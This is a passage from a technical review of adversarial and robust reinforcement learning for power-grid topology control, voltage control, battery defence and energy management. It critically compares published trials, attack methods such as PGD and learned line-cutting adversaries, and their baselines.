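Only Baidu's controller was clearly prepared to lose a line. It led at all times of the week, and whichever of the ten lines was lost, an overload was less likely than with the baseline that only reconnects lines. The Huawei and State Grid controllers did about as well as that baseline, despite their far higher contest scores. Omnes and colleagues suspect these two relied on repairing the damage. In several weeks of high demand, no controller stayed prepared for long.

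A grid that relies on corrective action after a line fails can still meet the N-1 rule, but only if the remedy is known before the failure. A controller that searches for a remedy only afterwards may succeed every time in a simulator and still give operators no grounds to rely on it.

The 2021 contest also rewarded controllers for warning a human operator between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and the results are more evidence of poor preparation. The two best entries each failed in 8 of the 24 weeks. One gave a valid warning before five of its failures and the other before four. The failures without a valid warning were often blackouts that came soon after the opponent cut a high-voltage line. Marot and colleagues then tried a warning rule that simulated the loss of each attackable line in advance. This raised successful warnings from 14 to 21 in 24 scenarios for a controller that never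 acted, but only from 10 to 13 for one that actively changed the grid.

### An adversary that learns where to cut

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, replaced the random opponent with a learned one. They held a contest-winning controller fixed and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, to train a second policy to disconnect lines. This adversary received a reward equal to the controller's loss and could cut one line every 50 steps, or roughly every four hours.

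The main target was the agent that won the earlier 2020 contest, which had no opponent. On the 36-substation grid, its average score was 41.2 without disturbances and −80.8 against the learned adversary. Under attack, it lasted about 35 steps, just under three hours, out of a possible three days. On a 14-substation grid, its score fell from 73.8 to −15.4. In most runs, cutting a single line was enough to cause a blackout.

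Random cuts alone caused most of this damage on the larger grid. Choosing lines uniformly at random lowered the score to −67.6, and the contest's weighted rule lowered it to −69.7. These scores are not directly comparable with the 19.10 that Omnes and colleagues measured for a similar controller under the same weighted rule, because Pan and colleagues allowed cuts nearly six times as often and used a different baseline. In their experiment, a score of zero meant matching the result of doing nothing on an undisturbed grid, whereas in the contest a controller scored zero if it did nothing under attack.

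The uncertainty set includes how often lines are cut as well as which lines can be cut. Baidu's developers prepared their controller for the weighted rule at one cut a day, and it performed well in tests by Omnes and colleagues. Pan and colleagues found that under the same rule at the higher frequency, its average reward fell from about 773,000 to 140,000. Against the learned adversary, the reward fell to 6,000 and the grid blacked out after about seven steps, or 35 minutes.

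The learned adversary also harmed controllers it had not been trained against. After training against the contest winner, it reduced the third-placed controller's score from 2.7 to −64.9. This suggests that it had found lines that matter to the grid itself, rather than a quirk of one policy. But an adversary trained against a much weaker controller only reduced the winner's score from 47.9 to −23.1. The severity of such a test therefore depends on the controller used to train the adversary, so a good result is hard to interpret unless the report identifies that controller.

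Pan and colleagues then tried to make the winning controller more robust. They trained it for 100 rounds without disturbance and another 100 against one of three adversaries, then tested each version against all three. The scores below come from a separate set of runs, so the original controller's score against the learned adversary is −76.5 rather than −80.8.

| Adversary in training | No cuts | Random cuts | Weighted random cuts | Learned adversary |
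|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −72.9 | −76.5 |
| Random | 42.2 | −60.2 | −51.4 | −85.7 |
| Weighted random | 44.9 | −69.3 | −54.9 | −82.8 |
| Learned | 56.3 | −24.1 | −16.3 | −39.0 |

Training against random cuts improved the score against random cuts but gave no protection against the learned adversary. The score against that adversary fell from −76.5 to −85.7, so the training might even have done harm, although three trained models and ten test scenarios are too few to be sure. The controller trained against the learned adversary did best in every column, including against random cuts, which it had not trained on.

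That controller also had the best undisturbed score, although robustness is supposed to reduce performance. This is probably because the original controller was far from optimal. It sometimes caused a blackout with no adversary present, while the retrained one finished all ten scenarios. Longer training can't fully explain the improvement, because the versions trained against random cuts had the same extra rounds and barely improved. Practice on harder cases seems to have fixed ordinary mistakes, so this result doesn't show that an already good controller could become robust without losing performance.

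Under attack, the retrained controller still scored −39.0. It kept the grid running for an average of 333 steps instead of 46, so the blackout came after about 28 hours instead of four. A real operator could do a great deal with the extra day, but the controller still did not prevent the blackout.

Even this result is somewhat generous, because only about a sixth of the lines could be attacked and Pan and colleagues had excluded those whose loss caused an immediate blackout. They excluded them because a controller can learn little from a blackout that leaves it no time to respond. But the N-1 rule is meant to prevent the loss of one line from causing such a collapse. A controller might have avoided it by rearranging the grid in advance, and the experiment could not reward that preparation.

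The adversary also stayed fixed while the controller trained, so the controller learned to handle one particular opponent. Pan and colleagues state the full max-min objective but leave solving it to future work, because earlier research had found that training both sides in turn was slow and did not produce more robust policies. As in the game with the two corridors, a new adversary trained against the new controller might find a different weakness, so −39.0 is an upper limit on the controller's true worst case.

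### Small grids since 2025

In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) trained the same controllers with and without an opponent that causes outages, on a grid of five substations. The contest scores lacked this controlled comparison. Training with the opponent lowered rewards, as expected, but made them vary less between runs.

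They also counted how many training steps a controller needed before it could finish a given week and never fail it again. For two weeks kept out of training, one design needed about 1.5 million steps on average without an opponent and about 0.1 million with one. The spread of the results without an opponent is consistent with four of the five runs learning quickly and the other never learning the task, so the opponent may mainly have prevented an occasional failed run. The tests included no outages, so the count doesn't measure robustness, but it supports the finding by Pan and colleagues that harder training can improve ordinary operation.

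In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) worked with the grid operators TenneT and 50Hertz to train controllers with a broader reward. Most controllers are rewarded only for spare capacity on the lines, but theirs were also penalized for switching often and for moving far from the grid's normal layout, in which every substation is a single junction and power has the most alternative routes. When random outages struck a five-substation grid, these policies were 30 percent more successful at preventing grid failure than a policy trained on line loading alone. Part of the gain may come from selection, because the researchers trained policies with different reward weights and kept the one that survived longest. They also tested on only two weeks of data. The approach is still attractive because it encourages preparation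 without requiring the designer to list every outage.

Outages have a much starker effect on the 14-substation grid. van der Sar and colleagues tested twelve variants of a PPO controller there against an opponent. None finished an episode, which covers four weeks, and all survived for less than 5 percent of the steps, or under a day and a half. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) uses the same grid but describes no opponent. A more elaborate PPO controller from the survey by van der Sar and colleagues survived 91.8 percent of the steps there. The paper's own controller, which searches through possible sequences of actions as AlphaZero does in chess, reached 98.43 percent.

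Zetto and colleagues conclude that their controller effectively solves this test grid. The conclusion is fair for an undisturbed grid, but the earlier results show that it implies little about performance once lines start to fail. They also found that the search worked about as well without a learned policy to guide it, and suggest that search and physical rules may contribute more to running a grid than the learned part does.

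Most of this work still uses weak opponents. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses one that disconnects random lines from a preset list, waits before attacking again and restores each line automatically. The opponent in RL2Grid also picks its line at random.

### Larger grids and several cuts at once

Newer contest grids are more demanding. They have 118 substations and 186 lines, divided into three regions. The opponent can cut one line in each region, so three lines may be out at once, but the controller may also act in all three regions during the same step.

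Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tested several controllers on this grid using five weeks held out from training. An ordinary PPO controller lasted an average of 113 steps out of 2,017, or about nine hours. Their method first trains a network to predict how heavily loaded the worst line will be after each possible action. It then keeps the 512 most promising of about 73,000 actions and lets the policy choose among them. This controller lasted 435 steps, or a day and a half. A version of the specialised software developed from the 2023 contest winner lasted 718 steps, or about two and a half days.

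On the 36-substation grid with no opponent, Dogoulis and Cordy's method survived 1,774 steps, close to the full week. The larger grid is harder for other reasons too, including more wind and solar power, so the opponent can't account for the whole difference. Dogoulis and Cordy also point out that their controller made only one change per step, although the rules allowed several.

The best results on a grid of this size come from a controller that does not use a learned policy. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. They entered it in AI4RealNet, the latest L2RPN contest, where 22 lines could be attacked. At each step, the controller takes candidate actions from a library and conventional optimisation, simulates the next ten minutes for each, and picks the one with the lowest cost. It can adjust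 generators and batteries as well as switches. In the final test it finished 189 of 208 weeks, and 99 percent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

That is 91 percent of the weeks, compared with 67 percent for the best entries of 2021. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the grids, opponents and permitted actions all differ. But controllers can now get through most weeks on a grid with three times as many lines, and do so quickly enough for real-time use.

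The controller benefited from a loophole in the contest rules, under which the opponent cancels its attack on a region if any of that region's attackable lines is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed this and had the controller keep one such line disconnected in each region. Over 764 practice weeks, the opponent then made only 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the controller did not disconnect these lines. The organisers of the 2021 contest had wanted an unpredictable opponent so that controllers would not adapt to its behaviour.

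The trick would be useless or harmful on a real grid. Lightning can strike a region that already has a line open, and a grid with three lines out is less able to withstand the next failure. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit the lost redundancy. The rule also penalises the good practice of reconnecting lines. A simple controller that did only that finished 92 of the 764 weeks, while one that did nothing finished 152, partly because each reconnection exposed the region to another attack.

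The main controller finished 706 of the practice weeks with the trick and 679 without it. The 679 figure is much better evidence of robustness, because without the trick the controller faced about three attacks a week instead of almost none.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned components. A network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable improvement, and one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written formula. A policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. They also trained models to predict whether the grid would survive outages several hours ahead, but these ranked a surviving case above a failing one only 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They caution that these results apply to the models they tested and not to learned control in general.

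Their proposed next step is to build an attacker that adapts its timing and targets to cause as much harm as possible, and to train controllers against several such attackers. The attackers in the 2025 and 2026 trials follow fixed random rules, so these trials don't show whether the newer controllers would withstand the kind of learned adversary that defeated the contest winners in 2021.

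## Simulator trials in voltage control, attack response, buildings, water and traffic

The opponents in the topology trials disconnected lines but did not alter the measurements. In voltage control research, the network often stays intact while the controller receives false readings.

Voltage is hard to manage in distribution networks, which carry power from the transmission grid to customers. Solar panels push it up around midday, and evening demand pulls it down. Operators correct it with capacitor banks, with tap changers, which adjust a transformer's ratio in steps, and increasingly with inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. An inverter can raise or lower the voltage nearby by injecting or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of the intended level, so 1.05 means 5 percent above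 that level.

### Training on falsified voltage readings

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained an agent on a standard test network with 123 buses (connection points) and 20 solar plants. The agent sets the inverters, capacitors, tap changers and batteries once an hour for a simulated day. The voltage at every bus should stay between 0.95 and 1.05, and the agent loses reward when voltages stray from 1.00, when devices operate and when the wires waste power. A neural network estimates the future reward of each available action, called its Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

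The adversary has full access to this network and may change any voltage reading by up to 0.1. It searches for harmful readings by projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. It adds a random error to each true reading, within the limit.
2. It identifies the action that the network rates lowest, and calculates which way each reading should move to push the agent towards that action.
3. It moves each reading by 0.0125 in that direction.
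4. If a reading is now more than 0.1 from the truth, it pulls the reading back to the limit.
5. It repeats the last three steps until it has made 20 moves.

Twenty moves add up to 0.25 and the allowed range is 0.2 wide, so the search can cross the whole range from any starting point. Chung and Zhang also used a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes a single move of up to 0.1.

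A limit of 0.1 is generous to the adversary. If a bus reads 1.00, its true voltage could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.10, and the agent can't tell whether to raise it or lower it. To be certain that the voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05, the agent would need a reading that is both at most 0.95 and at least 1.05, which is impossible. An agent that copes with this attack must therefore be getting information from somewhere else. The adversary doesn't alter the battery levels or the previous device settings, and demand in every test follows one of three daily profiles, scaled up or down by at most 20 percent. An agent that had learned good settings for a typical day might hardly need the voltage readings. The trial did not include a comparison with a fixed daily timetable that uses no sensors, which would have shown how much of the result comes from predictable demand.

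Training lasted 9,000 simulated days. The adversary made no attacks in the first 1,000, because strong attacks can stop an agent from learning the basic task, and then attacked with a probability of one half. In the published algorithm, the false readings enter only as the next state in the learning update. The agent therefore learns to value an action as though the grid had moved to the state that the false readings describe. This is closer to the robust Bellman equation than to the false-measurement problem of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, where the agent acts on false readings. The agent did act on false readings in the tests, so a good result there is some evidence that the training carries over to that problem.

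Chung and Zhang tested each agent for 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly steps. Each bus outside the limits counts as one violation, so a single step can include several.

| Readings in training | Readings in test | Average daily reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | −7.11 | 650 |
| True | False (FGSM) | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| True | False (PGD) | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| False (FGSM) | False (FGSM) | −9.43 | 0 |
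| False (FGSM) | False (PGD) | −10.35 | 257 |
| False (PGD) | False (FGSM) | −9.16 | 0 |
| False (PGD) | False (PGD) | −8.49 | 0 |

The agent trained on PGD attacks had no violations under PGD or FGSM attacks. The agent trained on FGSM attacks was safe against FGSM but not against PGD, so training against the weaker attack gave only partial protection against the stronger one. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in topology control.

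The improvement looks larger than it should because the ordinary agent performed poorly even when every reading was correct, with 650 violations. It also earned less reward on correct readings than the agents trained under attack, which scored −6.88 (FGSM) and −6.73 (PGD). Chung and Zhang suggest that attacks expose an agent to a wider range of conditions. This is plausible, and harder training also improved normal operation in the topology trials. But each figure comes from a single trained agent, and two runs of the same method can give quite different results. An ordinary agent that kept voltages within limits on a normal day would have been a fairer baseline.

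FGSM reduced the ordinary agent's reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused nearly twice as many violations. PGD searches for readings that lead the agent to actions with low Q-values, and it lowered those values about twice as much as FGSM did. But Q-values are only the agent's estimates, so the search can miss readings that would do more harm. Robust RL defines the worst case by reward, which makes FGSM the worse attack here, although a network operator would be more worried about PGD.

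The tests also used the same attacks and limit as the training. Adversarial training sometimes produces a network whose gradients no longer point towards harmful inputs, so PGD stalls without finding those that exist. Testing with a gradient-free search would have checked for this, and testing with a limit of 0.15 would have shown how quickly the protection fails outside the uncertainty set.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

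A research group led by Eric Veith in Oldenburg, Germany, has worked since 2018 on Adversarial Resilience Learning, in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of the same grid. Both agents learn, whereas PGD is a fixed procedure. The University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces*, updated in July 2026, describes the attacker as an "evil twin" of the agent that operates the grid.

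One of its examples is a street in Vienna where many residents drive electric cars and plug them in at about the same time after work. The researchers gave this pattern to the attacker, which quickly learned to use it against the grid, so the defender had to develop a counter-strategy. They then converted the defender's network into a decision tree to check that its strategy made sense. This is an attractive way to build an uncertainty set because it starts from a problem that operators have seen and gets harder as the defender improves. But the article gives no figures, and Veith says that field tests on a real grid are hardly feasible at present.

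The group's published trials are more modest. In the first, *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (2018), the attacker controlled all the tap changers and the defender all the generators and loads. Late in the simulation, the attacker pushed voltages above 1.05 despite the defender's efforts. The results do not clearly explain why. The two agents earned positive rewards about equally often, and at the step examined they were using different average voltages to assess the grid. A defender that measures the wrong average can earn rewards while part of the grid is failing.

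In a later trial, only the attacker learned. Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, gave it control of solar plants at three buses of a medium-voltage grid. (DERs are distributed energy resources, such as solar panels and batteries.) Inverters at six other buses followed a fixed rule,

q(t + 1) = q(t) − D · (V(t) − 1),

where q is the inverter's reactive power, V is the local voltage and D sets how strongly the inverter reacts. The rule stops at the inverter's physical limits.

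If one unit of reactive power changes the local voltage by x, the rule removes a share D·x of any voltage error at each step. When D·x is 0.5, the error halves each time, but when it is 1.5, the correction overshoots and leaves an error half as large in the other direction. An attacker can exploit this by shifting its own reactive power back and forth so that the other inverters' corrections add to the disturbance. The learning attacker learned to do this without any hint in its reward, and pushed voltages outside the permitted band.

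Veith and colleagues conclude that a defender also needs to adapt. Their trial supports this only weakly, because it used one value of D and included no learning defender. A gentler setting of the same rule might have been enough. They acknowledge that they gave the attacker very large solar plants, of 45 to 50 megawatts, so that the effect would appear in a short simulation. They also acknowledge leaving out the grid's rules on how fast voltage may change. Under those rules, they write, an operator would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation.

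Veith, Logemann and colleagues (2024) then worked on the defender in *Imitation Game*. At each step, a learned policy and the same fixed rule both propose settings, and the agent scores the voltages that its internal grid model predicts for each proposal. It applies the proposal from whichever of the two has the better running average score. The learned policy also trains on the fixed rule's proposals, so it learns from three examples per step instead of one.

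Over 5,760 steps, the combined agent caused no violations, even while learning, whereas a purely learned agent caused many during training. The fallback works somewhat like a shield, but it compares average scores instead of checking each action against a limit, so it can react late. Suppose the learned policy averages 0.95 and the fixed rule 0.90, and each new score moves the average a tenth of the way towards itself. If the learned policy starts proposing settings that score 0.5, its average falls to 0.905, which is still above the fixed rule's, so the agent applies them. It switches to the fixed rule at the next step, when the average falls to 0.86. With slower averaging, it would apply several bad proposals before switching.

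Veith and colleagues did not test the combined agent against an attacker and leave that to future work. The agent falls back on a rule that the 2022 trial had already shown an attacker can exploit, and a combined agent is no safer under attack than its fallback rule.

The evidence for joint training is more direct in false data detection. Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, trained one agent to find ways of falsifying inverter data and another to detect and locate the false data. The detecting agent did better than one trained offline on labelled examples. Detection alone doesn't keep voltages within limits, though, because someone still has to decide what an inverter should do once its data can't be trusted.

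### Batteries against the loss of four generators

*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-level method for defending against an attacker who takes over power stations and cuts their output.

A planner sets the cheapest dispatch that keeps all voltages and line flows within limits on the undisturbed grid. An optimiser then looks for the worst attack on this dispatch. For each vulnerable generator i, it chooses an attack strength yᵢ between 0 and 1, which reduces the generator's output from pᵢ to

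pᵢ(1 − yᵢ).

The strengths can total at most four, so the attacker can shut down four generators completely. A learned policy then observes the damaged grid and sets how much each battery charges or discharges and how much reactive power it supplies. One generator that the attacker can't reach covers any remaining difference between supply and demand.

The policy trained on such attacks for 200,000 iterations, which took 27.6 hours. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues tested it on standard grids with 30 and 57 buses and report no violations in 500 test scenarios. The average cost gap from an optimal power-flow solution was 5.2 percent on the smaller grid and 2.04 percent on the larger one, with maximum gaps of about 7 and 6 percent. Each decision took 0.21 milliseconds. Elsewhere they give the number of test scenarios as 5,000 and do not explain the difference, which matters because 5,000 tests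 without a failure are much stronger evidence than 500.

The cost gap shows how far the learned policy falls short of an optimiser. The study does not compare this policy with one trained without attacks, so it cannot show how much robust training adds to the cost.

The attacks were also narrower than "the worst loss of up to four generators" suggests. The attacker can only hit generators that have a battery beside them. The 57-bus grid has four batteries, so if each is beside one generator, the attacker can hit every eligible generator within its limit of four. The 30-bus grid has five batteries, which leaves five ways to shut down four generators completely, plus various partial attacks. The policy may have learned to handle this small set of attacks without learning to respond to an unfamiliar loss.

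There may also be a misprint in the attacker's objective. The printed formula rewards the attacker for the smallest violation anywhere on the grid, whereas the defender's formula penalises the largest. The smallest overload is zero if even one line is within its limit, so the formula, taken literally, rewards the attacker for raising costs and almost not at all for causing violations. In the detailed example for the 30-bus grid, the attack lowered the voltage at the worst-hit bus from about 1.01 to 0.97, which is still within the limits. The lines were in more danger. The flow on one rose from 35 megawatts or less to about 252, and the batteries brought it back to an acceptable level.

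The batteries are very large. Each stores 1,000 megawatt-hours, starts 90 percent full and can deliver between 30 and 80 megawatts, depending on the unit. If a battery can run down to empty, it can supply full power for 11 to 30 hours, and the test lasts 24 hours, so running out is seldom a concern. Each battery also stands beside a generator that might fail, so a simple rule could have it replace that generator's lost output. This rule might not find the cheapest response, but it is the obvious benchmark for whether the grid needs a learned policy.

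In the study, solving the battery problem directly was 817 times slower than using the learned policy, and a controller that repeatedly plans five steps ahead was 14,805 times slower. If these are ratios of running time, the direct solver took about 0.17 seconds and the planning controller about 3.1 seconds. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues argue that emergency control must act in under a second and that conventional solvers need seconds to minutes. But by their own figures, the direct solver was fast enough on this grid. The case for learned policies is stronger on larger grids, where solving the problem directly takes longer.

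### What the convergence theorem covers

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues describe their method as having theoretical safety guarantees. Their main theorem states that training converges to a stationary point, which is a set of network weights where small changes no longer improve the training objective. Much better weights may exist elsewhere. The theorem doesn't show that the trained network will keep a grid within its limits, least of all in states that didn't occur in training.

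Another theorem shows that violations stay below a chosen tolerance ε at a stationary point if the penalties for them are large enough. For limits such as line ratings, the required penalty weight is M/ε, where M is a cap on another set of weights that training adjusts. But training stopped after 200,000 iterations, and a levelled-off reward curve doesn't prove that the network had reached a stationary point.

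The theorems' assumptions are also a problem. Both theorems need a policy that is smooth everywhere, but the network is built from ReLU units, whose output has a kink where the input is zero. Smooth units could fix this. The requirement that the grid's constraints be independent of each other in a certain mathematical sense is harder to meet. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues expect it to hold in normal operation, but the policy is meant for a grid under attack.

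They also claim that their method keeps the policy safe throughout training. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, an optimiser finds the closest safe one, and the batteries carry out a blend:

executed action = β × proposal + (1 − β) × closest safe action.

The weight β rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 steps, so the policy gradually takes over. Suppose the policy proposes discharging a battery at 80 megawatts when the lines can take at most 50. At β = 0.5, the battery discharges at 65 megawatts, which is still too much. Once β is above zero, every unsafe proposal produces an unsafe blend. The blend is closer to the proposal than the nearest safe action is, so if it were safe, the optimiser would have returned it instead. The violations start small and grow with β. They do no damage in a simulator, but the method would not be safe for training on real equipment. After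 training, the optimiser is removed, and nothing checks the policy's actions before the batteries carry them out.

The measurements stay accurate throughout, although an attacker who can control a power station might also be able to falsify its data. Chung and Zhang's study has the opposite limitation, because its adversary changes readings but never disables equipment.

In a related approach, Wei, Chan and colleagues train both an attacker and a defender that sets the dispatch, for losses of one to three components (*Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation with Defender-Attacker Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*). They report better results than both conventional and learned benchmarks. A defender that adjusts the dispatch can prepare for a loss, as the N-1 rule requires, whereas the battery policy can only respond afterwards.

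### From wind farms to buildings, water and traffic

A turbine at the front of a wind farm leaves slow, turbulent air behind it. Turning the turbine slightly away from the wind can steer this wake past those downstream, which may increase the farm's total power output. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tests learned controllers for this task against adversaries that falsify sensor readings.

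A wind-farm controller trained without adversaries did very well on true readings. In four of the adversarial tests, false readings removed most of the benefit of steering the turbines' wakes, but left power output not much worse than that of a farm that doesn't steer them. This failure is mild compared with a voltage controller pushing customers' equipment outside its limits, so a wind-farm operator could reasonably accept less robustness in return for more power on ordinary days.

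The study also compares several ways of training the controller and the adversary. Self-play produced the strongest adversary, which came to dominate the controller. Self-play may therefore be more useful for testing controllers than for training them.

These results don't transfer directly to buildings, water networks or traffic signals. Worst-case training has to suit how quickly a mistake causes harm in each system and whether the harm builds up. The figures in the examples below are illustrations, not trial results.

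A large building warms slowly because its walls and floors store heat. If a false reading turns off the cooling for five minutes, the occupants may not notice, so the main drawback of robust control is the extra energy it uses. If a temperature sensor may be wrong by 1 degree, a controller that must never exceed the limit may keep the building a degree cooler than necessary all summer. A second sensor would probably be cheaper. Data centres, where learned controllers have already run real cooling equipment, allow far less time to respond. Their servers keep producing heat, so a room can overheat within minutes if the cooling stops. The worst case therefore deserves more weight there.

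Small errors in a water network go unnoticed at first because storage tanks cover the shortfall, but the losses accumulate. Suppose customers draw 100 cubic metres an hour, a faulty meter reads 95, and the controller pumps only that much. The tanks lose 5 cubic metres an hour, and a reserve of 600 is gone in five days. Chung and Zhang's trial resets after 24 hours, and a water trial of that length would end before the tanks emptied. A water trial would need to run longer and include physical disturbances such as burst pipes and failed pumps.

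Traffic signals usually have separate hardware that prevents conflicting green lights, so a bad policy is more likely to cause delays than collisions. But delays can spread, as line overloads do. Suppose a street has room for 40 waiting cars, and its signal lets 10 through each minute. If 12 arrive each minute, the queue reaches the previous junction after 20 minutes and blocks drivers who don't need that street. If the uncertainty set allows at most 10 arrivals a minute, this never happens in training. Raising the maximum to 12 introduces a different kind of failure, so the policy's value may depend on a small change in the set that seemed unimportant.

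### Missing comparisons with simple controllers

The electricity trials use small test grids of at most 123 buses, while a large distribution company can have tens of thousands. The simulators calculate the grid's steady state at each step, so they leave out the first seconds after a disturbance, when generators may disconnect and a cascade can begin. Each controller's designers generally also chose the disturbances it faced.

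Larger grids would take much more computing time, but a comparison with a well-tuned conventional controller would take very little. Chung and Zhang's central agent depends on readings sent from across the network. An inverter that follows a simple rule, like those in Veith and colleagues' 2022 trial, needs only the voltage at its own terminals, so it keeps working as before if an attacker falsifies data on its way to the control centre. It might have withstood Chung and Zhang's test without any training, and they cite an autonomous scheme that works without outside communication.

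The simple rule is itself vulnerable to the back-and-forth attack that the Oldenburg attacker discovered. Chung and Zhang's adversary could not have carried out that attack because it controls no equipment. Testing both controllers against both attacks on the same grid would show whether adversarial training makes the network safer or only replaces one weakness with another.

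## Studies that vary the degree of caution

Most of the trials so far fixed one uncertainty set and compared controllers on it. A more direct way to measure the trade-off between robustness and performance is to keep the controller and data the same, widen the set in steps, and record cost and failures at each step. Such sweeps are rare in robust RL for energy. Most come from optimisation, in which a controller computes the best plan from an explicit model instead of learning a policy. They measure the same trade-off, because both kinds of controller guard against the worst case in a set whose size the designer picks. Most of these studies use Wasserstein sets, whose size is a radius that limits how far the adversary may move the expected probabilities.

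### A house with an electric car

In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an RL controller for a simulated house in Wellington, New Zealand. The controller runs a heat pump, a home battery, several appliances and the charger of an electric car, which should be at least 80 percent charged when it leaves each morning. The uncertainty is in when the driver leaves, when they return and how far they go.

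The car's total shortfall over a week, as a fraction of its battery, should stay within a budget of 0.35, or an average of 5 percentage points a day. The chance of exceeding the budget should be at most 10 percent for every pattern of driving within radius ε of the survey data. Standard RL methods can't train on that requirement directly, so Yuan and colleagues replace it with a stricter limit on the average:

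expected weekly shortfall ≤ 0.35 − 10.1ε − B/√0.1.

The term with ε allows for drivers who behave differently from those in the survey, and the last term allows for unusually bad weeks. The ε term uses up 29 percent of the budget at the study's standard radius of 0.01, and all of it at a radius of about 0.035. The software then holds the budget at a small minimum, so increasing the radius further does not tighten the budget.

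In the proof, B is half the range of possible weekly shortfalls. If the car could leave at its minimum charge of 20 percent every day, B would be 2.1 and the last term would be 6.6, about 19 times the budget, so no controller could meet the limit. Yuan and colleagues therefore use the standard deviation they observe during training, which is a reasonable estimate but isn't the bound the proof relies on.

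The controller normally has a shield that raises the charging rate whenever the car would otherwise miss its target. Yuan and colleagues switched this part of the shield off to see what the policy does by itself. With it off, widening the radius from 0 to 0.10 more than halved the number of days the car left undercharged and added NZ$202 to an annual cost of roughly NZ$3,000. They report results only for the two ends of this range, so we can't tell which part of it produced most of the improvement.

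A second comparison, also without the charging shield, adds caution in stages at the standard radius.

| What training guards against | Annual cost | Days below 80% charge | Weeks over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high average shortfall | NZ$2,883 | 288 | 65% |
| Bad weeks | NZ$2,997 | 245 | 18% |
| Bad weeks, with a margin for changed driving | NZ$3,028 | 205 | 9% |
| The same, plus practice on adversarial driving patterns | NZ$3,143 | 214 | 13% |

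Adding a margin for changes in driving cost NZ$31 and halved the number of weeks in which charging shortfalls exceeded the budget. Adversarial training cost another NZ$115 and brought no measurable improvement. However, the test used ordinary driving, and adversarial training is meant for unusual driving. Even with the best version, the car left undercharged on 205 days, because the weekly budget allows many small shortfalls. An owner who needs an 80 percent charge every morning would want a different constraint.

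With the shield on, the car never left undercharged, whether or not training included the robust parts. The annual cost was NZ$3,273 with them and NZ$3,109 without, a difference that could easily be chance variation between training runs. Yuan and colleagues then made the typical driver leave 2.6 hours earlier, return five hours later and travel three times as far, a shift about 26 times the radius. Costs rose by 7.0 percent with robust training, to about NZ$3,502, and by 8.7 percent without it, to about NZ$3,379. They count the smaller percentage rise in favour of robust training, but the ordinary controller was still cheaper because it started from a lower cost. Each controller missed the charging target on at most one day.

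### A taxi fleet and a single radius

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*, trained a policy for 1,000 simulated electric taxis, using trip records from New York. Every five minutes, the policy sends taxis to passengers, other districts or chargers. The chargers share one feeder, a supply line that can deliver 7,000 kilowatts.

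RL trains its value estimates towards a target, normally the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Here the target is

r − λρ + min over ξ of [ γ^Δ V(s′(ξ)) + λ·d(ξ, ξ̂) ].

ξ̂ is the recorded pattern of demand and travel times, and ξ is an alternative that the adversary may substitute. Δ is the number of steps that the action takes, ρ is the radius, and λ is what the adversary pays per unit of distance d from the record.

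Suppose λ is 100, ρ is 0.3 and a trip earns 10. The recorded pattern gives a discounted future value of 500. If demand moves to a neighbouring district, the value falls to 470, but the distance of 0.2 adds 20, for a total of 490. If demand moves across the city, the value falls to 440, but the distance of 0.8 adds 80, for a total of 520. The adversary picks the lowest total, 490, so the target is 10 − 30 + 490 = 470, compared with 510 in ordinary RL.

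After each update, λ rises if the adversary moved further than 0.2 and falls if it moved less, so this threshold effectively sets the degree of caution. The radius ρ has little influence on which action looks best because it subtracts the same amount from every action's target. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one threshold (0.2) and one radius (0.3), so their study gives a single point on the trade-off curve and a comparison with non-robust training.

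Profit was $1.22 million with robust training and $1.18 million without it. A third version, whose uncertainty set was based on a distance that ignored the city's geography, earned $1.14 million. In this test, a badly shaped uncertainty set was worse than none. The differences are small, and Nguyen and colleagues give a single profit figure for each version, so some of them could be due to chance.

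Charging peaked at 6,999 kilowatts and never exceeded the feeder's limit, whereas an ordinary learned controller reached 14,465 kilowatts. An optimiser corrects every proposed action to respect the limit and would do so at any radius, so this success doesn't come from robust training. Profit also depends far more on the optimiser than on robust training, and fell to $0.66 million without the optimiser.

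### Sweeps in controllers that optimise

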